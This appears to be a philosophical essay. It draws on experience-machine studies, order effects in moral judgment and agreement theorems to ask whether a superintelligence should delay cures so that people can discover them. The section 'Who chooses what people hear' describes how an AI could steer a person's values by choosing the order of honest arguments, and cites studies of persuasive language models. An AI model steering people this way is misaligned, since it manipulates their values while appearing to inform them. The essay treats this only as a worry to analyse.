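Volunteers who spent six months in a laboratory might want to find the cure themselves. People who want a superintelligence to hold back would expect that wish to last however much the volunteers later learned. Researchers have looked for a similar wish by asking people whether they would leave real life for a machine that made them happier.

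In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. The electrodes would give them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and they would believe it was real. They could choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library. Nozick expects people to refuse because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. He says they also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. He adds that many want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

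He then imagines other machines that would meet these objections. One would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be. Another, the result machine, would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He finds them disturbing mainly because of "their living of our lives for us".

A superintelligence that cures diseases is much more like the result machine than the tank. In the tank, a researcher only dreams that she has cured a disease, and her patients stay ill. With the result machine, her patients get well, but she isn't the one who cured them. People may refuse the tank because they want contact with reality or because they want to do things themselves. Only the second wish supports restraint, since everyone would still be living in the real world after an AI released a cure.

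Nozick also tells readers not to compare the machine with a life of torture, because he is asking whether it offers the best life. Most of the later experiments therefore ask people with fairly ordinary lives whether they would like to be happier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* accepts that someone with chronic pain or depression could reasonably want to enter. A healthy student's refusal is little evidence of what a patient should have to put up with.

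### Why most students refused

In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 84% of first-year students (66 of 79) chose reality when they read Nozick's original story. When Weijers asked why, 34% of those who refused the machine rejected some part of the story, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, some worried that the machine might break down, although readers are supposed to assume that it works perfectly. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to climb out of the tank every two years. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, though Nozick points out that everyone else could use a machine too.

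These reasons would lead to very different conclusions about a superintelligence. Someone who fears a breakdown is worried about safety. Someone who dreads the end of each two-year period doubts the machine's usefulness, because it might not make them as happy as it should. Someone with responsibilities to others wants those people looked after, and a safe AI might do that better than they could. Only the students who wanted to live their own lives gave a reason that bears on whether a superintelligence should hold back.

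Those students aren't always easy to identify. Weijers treated answers that called the machine scary or unnatural as signs of an overactive imagination, and found such signs in 10% of the refusals. But according to the encyclopedia, the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. A student who writes "unnatural" might mean that a life spent in a tank would not be her own, or that the electrodes frighten her, and better information about electrodes would help only with the fear.

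If every student who rejected part of the story had accepted the machine after learning that it worked, the share refusing would have fallen from 84% to about 55%. But some of them would probably have found another reason to refuse. When Weijers rewrote the story to remove such distractions, the share choosing the machine rose by 16 points, but roughly two-thirds still refused.

### Waking up in the tank

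In 2010, Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the question. In his scenario, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported how undergraduates answered three versions of this scenario.

| What the story said about their real life | Return to reality | Stay in the machine |
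|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If the students had mainly wanted reality, far more than half of them would have chosen Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, whether or not it is real. This is a case of status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. De Brigard (2025) adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people may be avoiding risk, and points to online worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

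Only 24 students answered each version, so the true figure behind the 54% could easily be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The 13% is the share who would leave the machine even if it meant going to prison. Some accounts quote only this figure, which makes it look as if hardly anyone cares about reality once they are used to the machine. Prisoners also have very little control over their lives, so even someone who badly wanted to steer her own life would have a reason to hesitate before leaving.

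Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that attachment to the present state favours reality in Nozick's story and the machine in De Brigard's, so De Brigard's story doesn't remove the bias. If De Brigard's students were similar to Weijers's, the share choosing reality fell from 84% to 54% when the starting point changed, and the share who would choose it without that attachment is probably somewhere in between. Weijers warns that the two groups may have differed in other ways.

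The students may also have had a better reason to stay plugged in than habit. Basil Smith, another critic, objected that De Brigard's stories do not treat relationships evenly. Anyone who unplugs loses everyone they have ever known, and we wouldn't usually call someone biased for choosing their friends over a move to Monaco.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 people in the United States, recruited online, whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would be vastly more enjoyable than reality and free of illness. They would meet improved versions of their favourite people there, but no real people. Of this group, 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68% of them thought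 they should accept.

So much of what looks like love of reality is love of particular people. This part of the refusal is no reason for restraint in medicine, because a cure doesn't take anyone's family away and may save some family members. But 32% thought they should stay in the real world even when nobody they loved was left in it. Some of them must have wanted reality, or a life of their own, quite strongly.

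Weijers also looked at who accepted the machine. In the first group, people who had felt depressed more of the time in the past week were more likely to accept, and people who said their lives were going well were more likely to refuse. He tested many possible explanations without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance, and the link with depression did not clearly appear in the second group. A real link would not be surprising, because people whose lives are going well have more to protect. They may also assume that everyone else does.

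### What Boris should do

Weijers tried to remove any bias toward the status quo by asking 77 students about an imaginary stranger called Boris. Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. About 55% of the students thought the machine would be best for him.

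That is about 40 points more than chose Nozick's original machine for themselves. Weijers attributes 16 points to the cleaner story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to Boris having already spent half his life in the machine. The last figure is a more careful estimate of attachment to the present state than De Brigard's students provide, because the same researcher compared stories that were otherwise nearly identical. So attachment to the present explains some of the refusal, but probably less than half.

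The 12-point effect of choosing for a stranger matters just as much for restraint. When people decide for someone else, they seem to care more about that person's happiness and less about whether the person's life is real. A researcher who wants humans to cure a disease themselves is also deciding for strangers, the people who have it. If she thought about those patients as the students thought about Boris, she might be less keen to make them wait.

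#### Real decisions and decisions that only feel real

An earlier version of the Boris story happens to test something close to agency itself. In 2011, Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". In the later version, people only felt as if they made such decisions, and they didn't really do the things they seemed to do. He says this was the only difference between the relevant stories.

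| | People in the machine make real decisions (2011) | Their decisions only feel real (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Boris has spent half his life in the machine | 60% choose the machine | 55% |
| Boris has always lived in reality | 48% | about 43% |

If people cared a great deal about making their own decisions, many more should have wanted the machine when the decisions in it were real. The difference was only five or six points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size (77 to 124 students in the top row). This is the most direct evidence in these experiments about the wish to decide for oneself, and it suggests that the wish is weak.

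But the students were reading about a stranger and may have skimmed the sentence. In both versions the decisions took place inside a machine, so they could not help or harm anyone outside it. Someone might care very much about making real decisions in the outside world and hardly at all about making them in a tank. The researchers in our example want to cure actual patients, and neither version of the machine would let them do that.

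### How much happiness reality is worth

Rowland noticed that Boris has to give up a lot of happiness if he chooses reality. The students who recommended the machine may have valued reality, but valued that much extra happiness more. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and asked 81 people online which he should choose. This time 73 of them, or 90%, said he should choose the real one. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

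The two results fit together if we think of reality as having a price. Let *h* be the extra happiness that the machine offers, and let *r* be the most happiness that a person thinks it is worth giving up for reality. The person chooses reality when

r > h.

In Rowland's story *h* is zero, so even someone who cares only slightly about reality should choose it, and about 90% did. In Weijers's story *h* is very large, and about 45% still chose reality. If the two groups were similar, about 45% of people would choose reality in Rowland's story but not in Weijers's, because they value it somewhat but not enough to give up so large an *h*.

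The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland's study because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 who chose reality mentioned wanting that option, and that most of them explained why reality matters in itself. This seems a reasonable defence, though people who have just chosen an answer may feel obliged to justify it.

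The encyclopedia has a better objection to stories like this, which it calls the freebie problem. If choosing reality doesn't mean giving up any happiness, even a person who is almost sure that only happiness matters should choose it, in case they are wrong. So the 90% shows how many people give reality any weight at all, but not how much. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments also play a part when people compare two equally happy lives. People may prefer the life of a real doctor to that of a doctor in the machine because only the real doctor helps anyone. Someone who reasons like this has no objection to an AI that does even more good.

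The same distinction applies to a superintelligence. If people and the AI would prove a theorem on the same day, most of us might say that people should do it, since nobody loses anything. With the disease, people who want to find the cure themselves would have to say how long patients should wait for it. Researchers could ask the hospital and laboratory volunteers about waits of a week, a year and ten years. The answers would give a measure like *r* for doing things oneself, but in time spent ill instead of happiness lost.

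A survey that only asked whether people want AI to do medical research would not separate the wish for humans to make discoveries themselves from the fear of accidents. If a good course on AI made people more willing to use it, we would not know whether they cared less about human discovery or had stopped being afraid.

### A pill instead of a tank

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% of people chose the experience machine in Hindriks and Douven's (2018) short version of Nozick's story. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gave people pleasant experiences, 53% chose the pill.

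The encyclopedia warns against comparing the two directly. The pill makes you feel better about the world but doesn't replace it, so refusing the pill can't show that you want contact with reality. You might refuse it because you want your feelings to fit your circumstances, for example, to feel sad at a funeral.

The difference between the pill and the tank is useful for studying agency, though. A woman who takes the pill can still go to work, argue with her brother and raise her children, while in the tank she only seems to do these things. If people care about acting in the world, more of them should accept the pill than the tank, and they did, by 24 points. But people are also far more familiar with taking pills than with floating in a tank with electrodes in their heads, and we can't tell how many of the 24 points come from this.

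Nearly half refused even the pill, which would have left them free to run their own lives, so they must have had other reasons for refusing. Many people who refused the tank presumably had the same reasons.

### Turning the question round

In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to check whether people oppose a change only because it is a change. If someone thinks it would be bad to have more of something and also bad to have less, they should explain why the present amount happens to be the best one. EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes this from a related method, describing the proposed change as if it were already the way things are. De Brigard's visitor in sunglasses is an example of the related method.

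Computers already search for drugs and read scans, and hardly any medical researcher would want them to do less, so that people had to do every calculation by hand. A defender of restraint who thinks it would be bad if computers did much more therefore needs to explain why the right amount of help is roughly the current amount, when people two generations ago might have said the same while using slide rules.

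He could answer that change can be painful, and that researchers who have trained for twenty years can't start again overnight. He might also say that a calculator differs from an AI that does everything, because present machines take over the dull work and leave him the interesting part. The second answer is better, because it would still make sense to someone who had grown up with the AI. The first is a reason for the AI to warn researchers in advance, or to help them find other work.

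Now suppose, following De Brigard, that the AI has been curing new diseases within a day for the past fifty years. Somebody proposes to stop using it in medicine so that people can make the discoveries again, though the next cure would then take about ten years. I expect few people would vote for this, and those who did would struggle to justify it to a family whose child died during the wait. But suppose the AI has also been proving every theorem on the day someone states it. If mathematicians asked it to stop, and nobody needed the theorems for anything else, many people might find the request reasonable. If so, the wish to do things oneself would survive the change of starting point in mathematics, but mostly not in medical research.

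Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which we can apply to the same case. Suppose an earthquake destroys half the world's laboratories, and people ask the AI to make up for the lost research so that cures keep coming as fast as before. Ten years later, the laboratories have reopened. If the AI carries on, cures will come faster than they ever have. Should people ask it to stop?

A person who objected to the AI's help before the earthquake but sees no reason to end it now was probably attached to the old arrangement rather than to human discovery. Someone who does want to end it objects to the help whichever arrangement came first, so habit doesn't explain their view. They may still be wrong about what the patients should have to bear.

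### Do philosophers choose better?

One way to estimate what people would want on reflection is to ask philosophers, who have usually thought about the experience machine for longer than students have. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr (2018) compared philosophers with other people on several versions of the story and found the philosophers' answers only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers misread the story or added something to it, compared with 39% of the others. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although readers are supposed to set such duties aside.

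We also don't know whether philosophers' opinions come from what they have learned. People who already think there is more to life than pleasure may be more likely to study philosophy, and many textbooks then present the experience machine as proof of that view. Weijers found no statistically significant difference between philosophy students and marketing students, but they were all in their first year, so the philosophy students had had little time to learn philosophy.

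In the PhilPapers survey, professional philosophers answer yes or no to whether they would enter Nozick's experience machine. Carrier complains on his website that the survey doesn't record their reasons, which was what Nozick wanted to find out. A philosopher who refuses because of his husband and one who refuses because she wants to write her own books would both count as a no. So even if philosophers refused more often than other people, we could not conclude that thinking had strengthened their wish to do things themselves.

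Löhr's comparison is still some evidence about idealization. If people with years of practice in argument still worry about things they are supposed to ignore in a story, then thinking longer may improve people's judgment less than expected. But idealization would also give people facts they now lack, and it might make them patient enough to read the story carefully.

Nozick doubted that more thinking always helps. In 1989, he advised readers who would enter the machine to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse, since they might have changed their minds only because of a theory that nothing matters except experience. His critics are more suspicious of the first impulse, which may come from a fear of electrodes or a dislike of change. Both could be right about different readers. One student may refuse until she realises that the machine is safe, and then sensibly accept. Another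 may accept because he has just read a clever book about pleasure, and would regret it later if the machine let him remember his choice.

Nozick also thinks a connection with reality matters whether or not people want it, so he would still think so if everyone reflected for fifty years and then asked for the tank. An AI following CEV could not take that view, because it would have to go by what people wanted after those fifty years.

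## How the order and starting point of reflection can change its result

Fifty years of reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions. A young chemist's view of AI, for example, may depend on which of two teachers she meets. The first volunteers at a hospice and takes her along, and after some years of this she thinks nobody should wait a day for a cure. The second lets her work freely in his laboratory, and she comes to think that an AI should leave chemistry to chemists. She may read the same books in either case, only in a different order. In both cases she ends up knowing far more than she does now, without having made a mistake that anyone could point out to her.

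This would be path dependence, meaning that the result of reflection depends on where it starts or on the order in which arguments and experiences come. If people's wishes about a superintelligence are path dependent, idealization by itself favours neither rapid help nor restraint. An AI trying to work out what the chemist would want on reflection would first have to choose a course of reflection for her, and that choice might determine the answer.

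People's early values don't seem to fully determine the views they reach later. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, gives the example of a child who thinks all violence is atrocious. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, or to support a strong state that keeps the peace by force. Similarly, someone who hates to see people helpless could come to want a superintelligence to rescue them at once, or could want them to become able to rescue themselves. Ammann argues that saying the adult's view was hidden in the child all along doesn't help anyone predict that view. An AI that could examine the child's brain might predict better, but if the view depends on later events, the brain alone doesn't determine it.

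### Puppies or patterns of light

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, which discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. He finds the view attractive, partly because it explains how people can be wrong about what they want, as Fred was when he asked for box A.

Fred already had a clear aim, though, and lacked only a fact. A robot built to make as many paperclips as possible also has a clear aim, so more information will help it make more paperclips. But people mostly have a tangle of wishes, habits and half-formed principles, which idealization is supposed to turn into clear aims. On this view, a person's true aims are whatever idealization produces, so nobody can check the result against them.

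Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too would call that brainwashing now, but after reading the book he would say it had opened his eyes. In the same way, a patient's memoir of chronic pain might lead a defender of restraint to favor rapid help, and a good biography of Marie Curie might lead a supporter of rapid help to favor restraint.

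A fully informed person would have read all the arguments, but a being that knew everything would hardly be a person any more. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors and cannot explain why. The present Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass. He may be missing something precious, or his improved self may have gone astray, and he can find no fact that settles which. In Yudkowsky's terms, the wish for the mirrors is very distant, which is a reason for caution, but an AI couldn't use distance alone to determine which of two distant wishes is really Carlsmith's.

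If people chose their own method of reflection, some would choose one that protected their present opinions from ever changing. People are also often as divided about how to think as about what to want. Asking their idealized selves to choose would be circular, because who those selves are depends on the method. Carlsmith points out that if he could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, he could probably also get you to describe this as seeing the light. People's approval of a course of reflection after they have been through it is therefore weak evidence that it was a good one.

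Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose their values, because there may be none for them to discover. Their possible selves can give them advice, but people don't have to follow it. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend could refuse to follow that self.

This is reasonable advice for a person, but it creates a difficulty for CEV. If Carlsmith is right, the AI may find only what several possible versions of the chemist would want, and the actual chemist would have to decide which of them to listen to. If the AI decided for her, it would be choosing her values while claiming to have discovered them.

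Carlsmith still thinks people can be wrong about what to value. He is content to call spending his life eating bricks a mistake, because hardly any plausible version of him would want to do it. Probably very few versions of anyone would want children to go on dying of malaria, whichever teachers they had met. The problem is more serious for ageing, grief and chemistry, where well-informed people might reach very different conclusions.

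### One mind, many lives

Critics of "full-information" theories, which define a person's good as what they would want if they knew everything relevant, had raised related problems much earlier. In 1988 David Velleman objected to the philosopher Richard Brandt's version, in which people picture the relevant facts vividly and see which of their desires remain. Velleman pointed out that the same fact can affect people differently depending on how it is presented. A ten-year wait for a cure can accurately be described as 3,650 nights for a patient or as a short period in the history of medicine. People could also learn about it through a number, a photograph or an afternoon with a patient's daughter, and the facts don't determine which presentation is the right one.

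Wording also affects philosophers' judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, presented stories to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. In one story, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme is certain to save 200, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants instead read, equivalently, that 600 people would die under the first programme. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

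Readers may have had a good reason to prefer the certain programme, if they took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. The researchers doubt this because the answers to a second story moved towards those people gave under the opposite wording, although the words meant the same as before. A fully informed person would know both descriptions, but she would still have to decide whether to take the gamble, and she couldn't tell which answer was mistaken just by noticing that the wording had swayed her.

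In 1994 David Sobel asked whether one person could know what many different lives are like. Reading about a life is a poor substitute for living it, so an idealized person would presumably have to live each one and remember the others. But some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. A traditional Amish life, Sobel's example, must feel different to someone who remembers living in a dozen other ways. He considered having the person forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but he doubted that she could then compare them well.

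Sobel's problem is worse than usual here because defenders of restraint want idealized people to understand what it is like to be needed. A researcher can't fully understand this while she remembers that an AI has the cure ready. If she forgets about the AI, she can have the experience, but she is then experiencing a world with no superintelligence rather than comparing restraint with rapid help.

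Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people's characters affect what their lives are like for them. A bold person might have the best time of his life during a winter at a polar station that would make a timid person miserable. An idealized person would have to be bold to appreciate the first experience and timid to appreciate the second, and she would still need to have a particular character when she compared them. The original person might wonder why he should care about her verdict if that character is very different from his.

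A supporter of CEV can point out that nobody needs perfect knowledge of every life to improve on what people know now. Friends give good advice without having lived as Amish farmers. That reply is enough for a question like Fred's, but it helps less when the question is how many nights of someone's pain would be worth accepting for a sense of being needed. The answer there depends on the feelings that these philosophers think no single person can fairly compare.

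### Glad it happened that way

Suppose one town's hospital gets the cure tonight and another town waits ten years for its own researchers to find it. Neither town ever hears about the other. In the first town, a man's father recovers, and the two go fishing every Sunday until the father dies of something else. In the second, a woman nurses her father through the illness, marries a doctor she met on the ward and has two children. Some years later she helps test the new drug. If asked, both the man and the woman may well say that they wouldn't have wanted things to go differently.

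The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like these transformative. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she argues that having a child can change what people care about in ways they cannot foresee. So the woman may judge the ten years by different values after her father's illness than she did before it, and this change alone does not show which values the AI should use.

Elizabeth Harman showed in 2009 why being glad about a choice later is weak evidence that it was a good one. Parents who could cure their baby's deafness might reason that deaf adults are often glad to be deaf, so their child will be glad if they leave her as she is. Harman accepts that the grown child might reasonably be glad, since she would love her own life, with its friends and its language. But that wouldn't mean the parents had chosen well, because if they had cured her, she would have had a different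 life to love and would probably have been glad about that too.

The woman on the ward is in a similar position. Her children exist only because she met their father there, so her attachment to that past is more than the preference for the familiar that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to detect. It would be strange to ask her to wish her children away, however long she reflects, and further reflection might only deepen her gratitude. An AI could therefore raise one generation on struggle and another on relief, ask each about its upbringing, and find that both approved of the AI's choice.

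Everyone who received the cure in the first town can be asked about it, but in the second town, the patients who died during the wait can't be, and they are the people most likely to have objected. An AI that asked the survivors would get too favourable a picture of restraint. The first town has a much milder gap, since its researchers don't know what it would have been like to find the cure, but they can at least say that they wonder about it.

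### A toy model of two arguments

A toy model can show how the order of arguments might matter. The numbers are invented, and nobody's mind is this simple. Let *w* be the weight a person gives to quick relief, where 0 means leaving everything to people and 1 means relieving everything at once. The person starts undecided at 0.5 and hears two arguments. In the first version, the argument from suffering moves *w* halfway to 1, and the argument from agency moves it halfway to 0:

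suffering: *w* becomes (1 + *w*) / 2

agency: *w* becomes *w* / 2.

Someone who hears about suffering first goes up to 0.75 and then down to 0.375. Someone who hears about agency first goes down to 0.25 and then up to 0.625. Both hear the same two arguments, but each ends up on the side of the one they heard last.

People also tend to resist arguments against what they already think. In the second version, an argument against the person's current leaning moves them only a quarter of the way instead of half. Hearing the suffering argument first still takes the person from 0.5 to 0.75, but the agency argument then brings them down only to 0.5625. The other order gives 0.4375, so the person now ends up leaning towards whichever argument they heard first.

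| | Suffering first | Agency first |
|---|---|---|
| Version one, after one round | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Version one, after many rounds | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Version two, after one round | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| Version two, after many rounds | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The long-run values are those that a whole round leaves unchanged. In version one with suffering first, a round turns *w* into (1 + *w*)/4, which equals *w* only at 1/3. A person approaches 1/3 whether they start at 0.1 or 0.9, so the starting point soon stops mattering and the long-run value depends only on the order.

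Both people in version one end up in the same endless cycle, moving up to 2/3 whenever they hear about suffering and back to 1/3 whenever they hear about agency. The AI gets different answers only because it stops them at different points in the cycle. Each person's average over a full round is 0.5.

In version two, the person who heard about suffering first ends up moving between 0.8 and 0.6, and the other between 0.2 and 0.4. They never meet. The first argument gave each of them a leaning, and the leaning then weakened everything on the other side. An upbringing could do this just as well as an argument. Someone who started at 0.7 would stay above 0.5 even if every round began with agency, and someone who started at 0.3 would stay below it even if every round began with suffering. (A weaker leaning, such as 0.6, may leave a person crossing back and forth over the midpoint.)

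If only the order of reflection matters, the AI can avoid being misled by choosing carefully when to ask people what they want. Timing won't solve the problem if early leanings matter too, because a person's answer will still reflect early influences, such as their first teacher, whenever the AI asks.

Real arguments also become less persuasive when people have heard them before. If each argument in version one has half as much effect each time it is repeated, the swings die away, but people who hear the suffering argument first still end at about 0.43, and those who hear the agency argument first end at about 0.57. Both groups would feel that they had made up their minds, and they would not be able to tell from their own experience that the order had affected the result.

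### The switch and the footbridge

Most of the evidence about order comes from the trolley problem, which philosophers have debated for decades. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it by pushing a man into its path. Many people accept flipping the switch, and most reject pushing the man.

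In the trolley problem, people who first read about pushing someone in front of the trolley to save five others tend to be harsher afterwards about flipping a switch that diverts it towards one person. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In their 2015 study, 24% of all respondents who read the switch and push cases gave them the same moral rating when the switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. Other participants read about a trapdoor instead of a push. Across both versions, 26% of the philosophy professors who specialised in ethics rated the two cases the same when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%. There were only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance,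 but it doesn't suggest that expertise protects people from order effects.

The order may also affect which principles people endorse. Many philosophers explain the difference between the two stories with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Participants in both studies said whether they agreed with this doctrine. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports what happened when a second pair of stories, about moral luck, pushed participants in the same direction as the first.

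| Share who endorsed the doctrine | Order that makes the stories seem different | Order that makes them seem alike |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2012, one pair of stories | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, 2012, two pairs | 70% | 28% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, 2012, two pairs | 62% | 29% |
| Philosophers, 2015, one pair | 59% | 62% |

If the 2012 figures are right, many philosophers judged the stories first and then picked a principle to fit. That would be a problem for idealization, because people usually hope that principles will correct their first impressions. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman couldn't replicate the effect on principles three years later, as the last row shows. The evidence for the effect on judgments of particular stories is much stronger, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later work has confirmed that effect.

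A student who has never thought about pushing anyone might learn something from the first story, and that would be a good reason to change their mind about the second. This explanation is less plausible for the philosophers, since 77% of them said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine. Those who said their opinion had been stable before the experiment shifted no less than the others.

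Order affects some moral judgments more than others. On a seven-point scale from good to bad, the average rating for flipping the switch went from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating for pushing the man moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order shifts only judgments of actions that people normally accept, and only when a story about an unacceptable action comes immediately before. People would probably think it wrong to let a child die of malaria so that researchers can enjoy the search, wherever the case came on the list. Their opinion of an AI that cures heartbreak might depend much more on order, and differ according to whether they had just been thinking about the child or about the Culture.

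### Who chooses what people hear

Someone has to choose the order of the arguments, and in version two of the toy model that choice can change which side a person settles on. Take a person who has settled into moving between 0.6 and 0.8 and has just heard an argument from suffering. An adviser then presents three arguments from agency in a row. The first two move the person from 0.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.45. The third has a larger effect because the person now leans toward restraint, and it moves them to 0.225. After that the adviser can go back to strict alternation. The next argument from suffering brings the person up only to 0.42, and they stay on the side of restraint from then on. Every argument may have been honest, and anyone who looked at the whole course of reflection would see an almost perfect balance between the two kinds of argument.

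AI systems are already persuasive enough to make this a practical worry. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or a language model. When the model had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than humans in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models changed more minds when they filled their answers with facts and figures, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

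The people in the British experiment presumably felt that they were becoming better informed, which is also how idealization is supposed to feel. A safe AI that did what its makers meant would not tell them anything false, but it would still have to choose which of an enormous number of true things to present and when. It could, without lying, introduce the chemist to a hundred patients before she met a single researcher.

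Yudkowsky's advice that the AI should "shut up and help" deals with only half of this problem, because it covers only the arguments of living people. To work out what people would want after fifty years, the AI has to model what they would hear during those years, and from whom. Even if it never spoke to the chemist, it would still be choosing who teaches the simulated version of her. It could choose at random, which would be impartial, but then a patient's cure could depend on the draw.

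### Whether more time would help

Supporters of idealization can fairly say that all this evidence comes from hurried people, since the philosophers spent only a minute or so on each story. With fifty years, they could hear every argument many times, read about order effects and revisit any hasty judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are themselves inclined to think that enough expertise would make a difference. They wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work helped make the trolley problem famous, to judge the switch case differently depending on which story she read first.

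The researchers also tested a small amount of extra reflection. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case. The typical time spent on the first trolley story doubled, from 49 seconds to 98. This changed people's opinions, since 39% of them rated the two stories the same, compared with 54% of those who had no such instructions. But the order of the stories mattered just as much as it did without the instructions. A minute and a half is far shorter than fifty years, so this result neither refutes nor supports the reply.

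In the toy model, more time slightly widens the gap between the two people. In version one, they are 0.25 apart after one round and 0.33 apart after many. In version two, the gap grows from 0.125 to 0.2. Taking each person's average over a round closes the gap in version one, where both come out at 0.5, but widens it to 0.4 in version two, where they come out at 0.7 and 0.3.

Longer reflection also gives people more chances to lose a value permanently. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a LessWrong post, points out that people usually stop reflecting when they no longer feel any urge to change their values, which means they are judging their values by those same values. The post gives the example of someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Dropping one of the two makes this much easier, but the dropped value is then unlikely to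 come back. Similarly, somebody torn between the interests of patients and researchers might decide when tired that meaning is an illusion, or that pain is good for people. They would then be more consistent and calmer, and the AI might mistake their calm for a sign that they had finished working through the question.

One commenter under the post suggested requiring that a person's values stay at least as complex as they were. That would prevent some of these losses, but it would also prevent people from giving up a prejudice that made their values more complex.

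Unlike a human adviser, an AI could model the chemist with each teacher, or with the arguments in either order, and compare what she wanted at the end. If both versions of her wanted malaria gone tonight, the choice of teacher would not have affected her view on malaria. This comparison is a much better test than asking one version whether she felt sure. It would also reveal the influence of the adviser's three arguments in a row, because another adviser's three would lead to a different conclusion.

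The AI couldn't try every possible course. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 different orders, and the chemist's teachers, her books and the person she marries could vary too. It could try a few thousand courses at random and see how often she ended up wanting each thing. If she wanted the AI to leave chemistry alone in 60% of them, that would be what Yudkowsky calls spread. But the 60% depends on which courses the AI counted as reasonable and how often it included each one. The two older chemists would probably disagree about whether it should have included the one with the hospice twice as often.

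## Whether reflection can be shown to converge, and what to do if it cannot

If every reasonable course of reflection led the chemist to the same wish, the AI wouldn't have to decide how often to send her to the hospice. A proof of this would also have to cover the billions of other people the AI deals with, and what people want as well as what they believe. It would have to show that their wishes agree closely enough to determine whether the AI should release the cure tonight. It also couldn't define "reasonable" reflection as reflection that reaches the right conclusion, because then the result would be true by definition.

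Nobody has proved anything like this. Mathematicians have shown, however, that under some conditions people's beliefs must come to agree.

### When beliefs have to agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

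Suppose two doctors, Ruth and Martin, both start with a 50% estimate that human researchers will find the cure within ten years. Ruth sees a laboratory result that is three times as likely if the researchers will succeed as if they will fail, so she moves to 75%. Martin sees a separate result that points to failure just as strongly, so he moves to 25%. They then tell each other their figures. If each trusts the other's reasoning, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The two results cancel out, and both doctors return to 50%.

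These conditions are demanding, because people rarely start with the same probabilities or trust each other's reasoning completely. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result that does not require people to start with the same probabilities. Roughly, if neither person rules out anything the other thinks possible, and both keep seeing the same evidence, their forecasts of what comes next will almost certainly converge.

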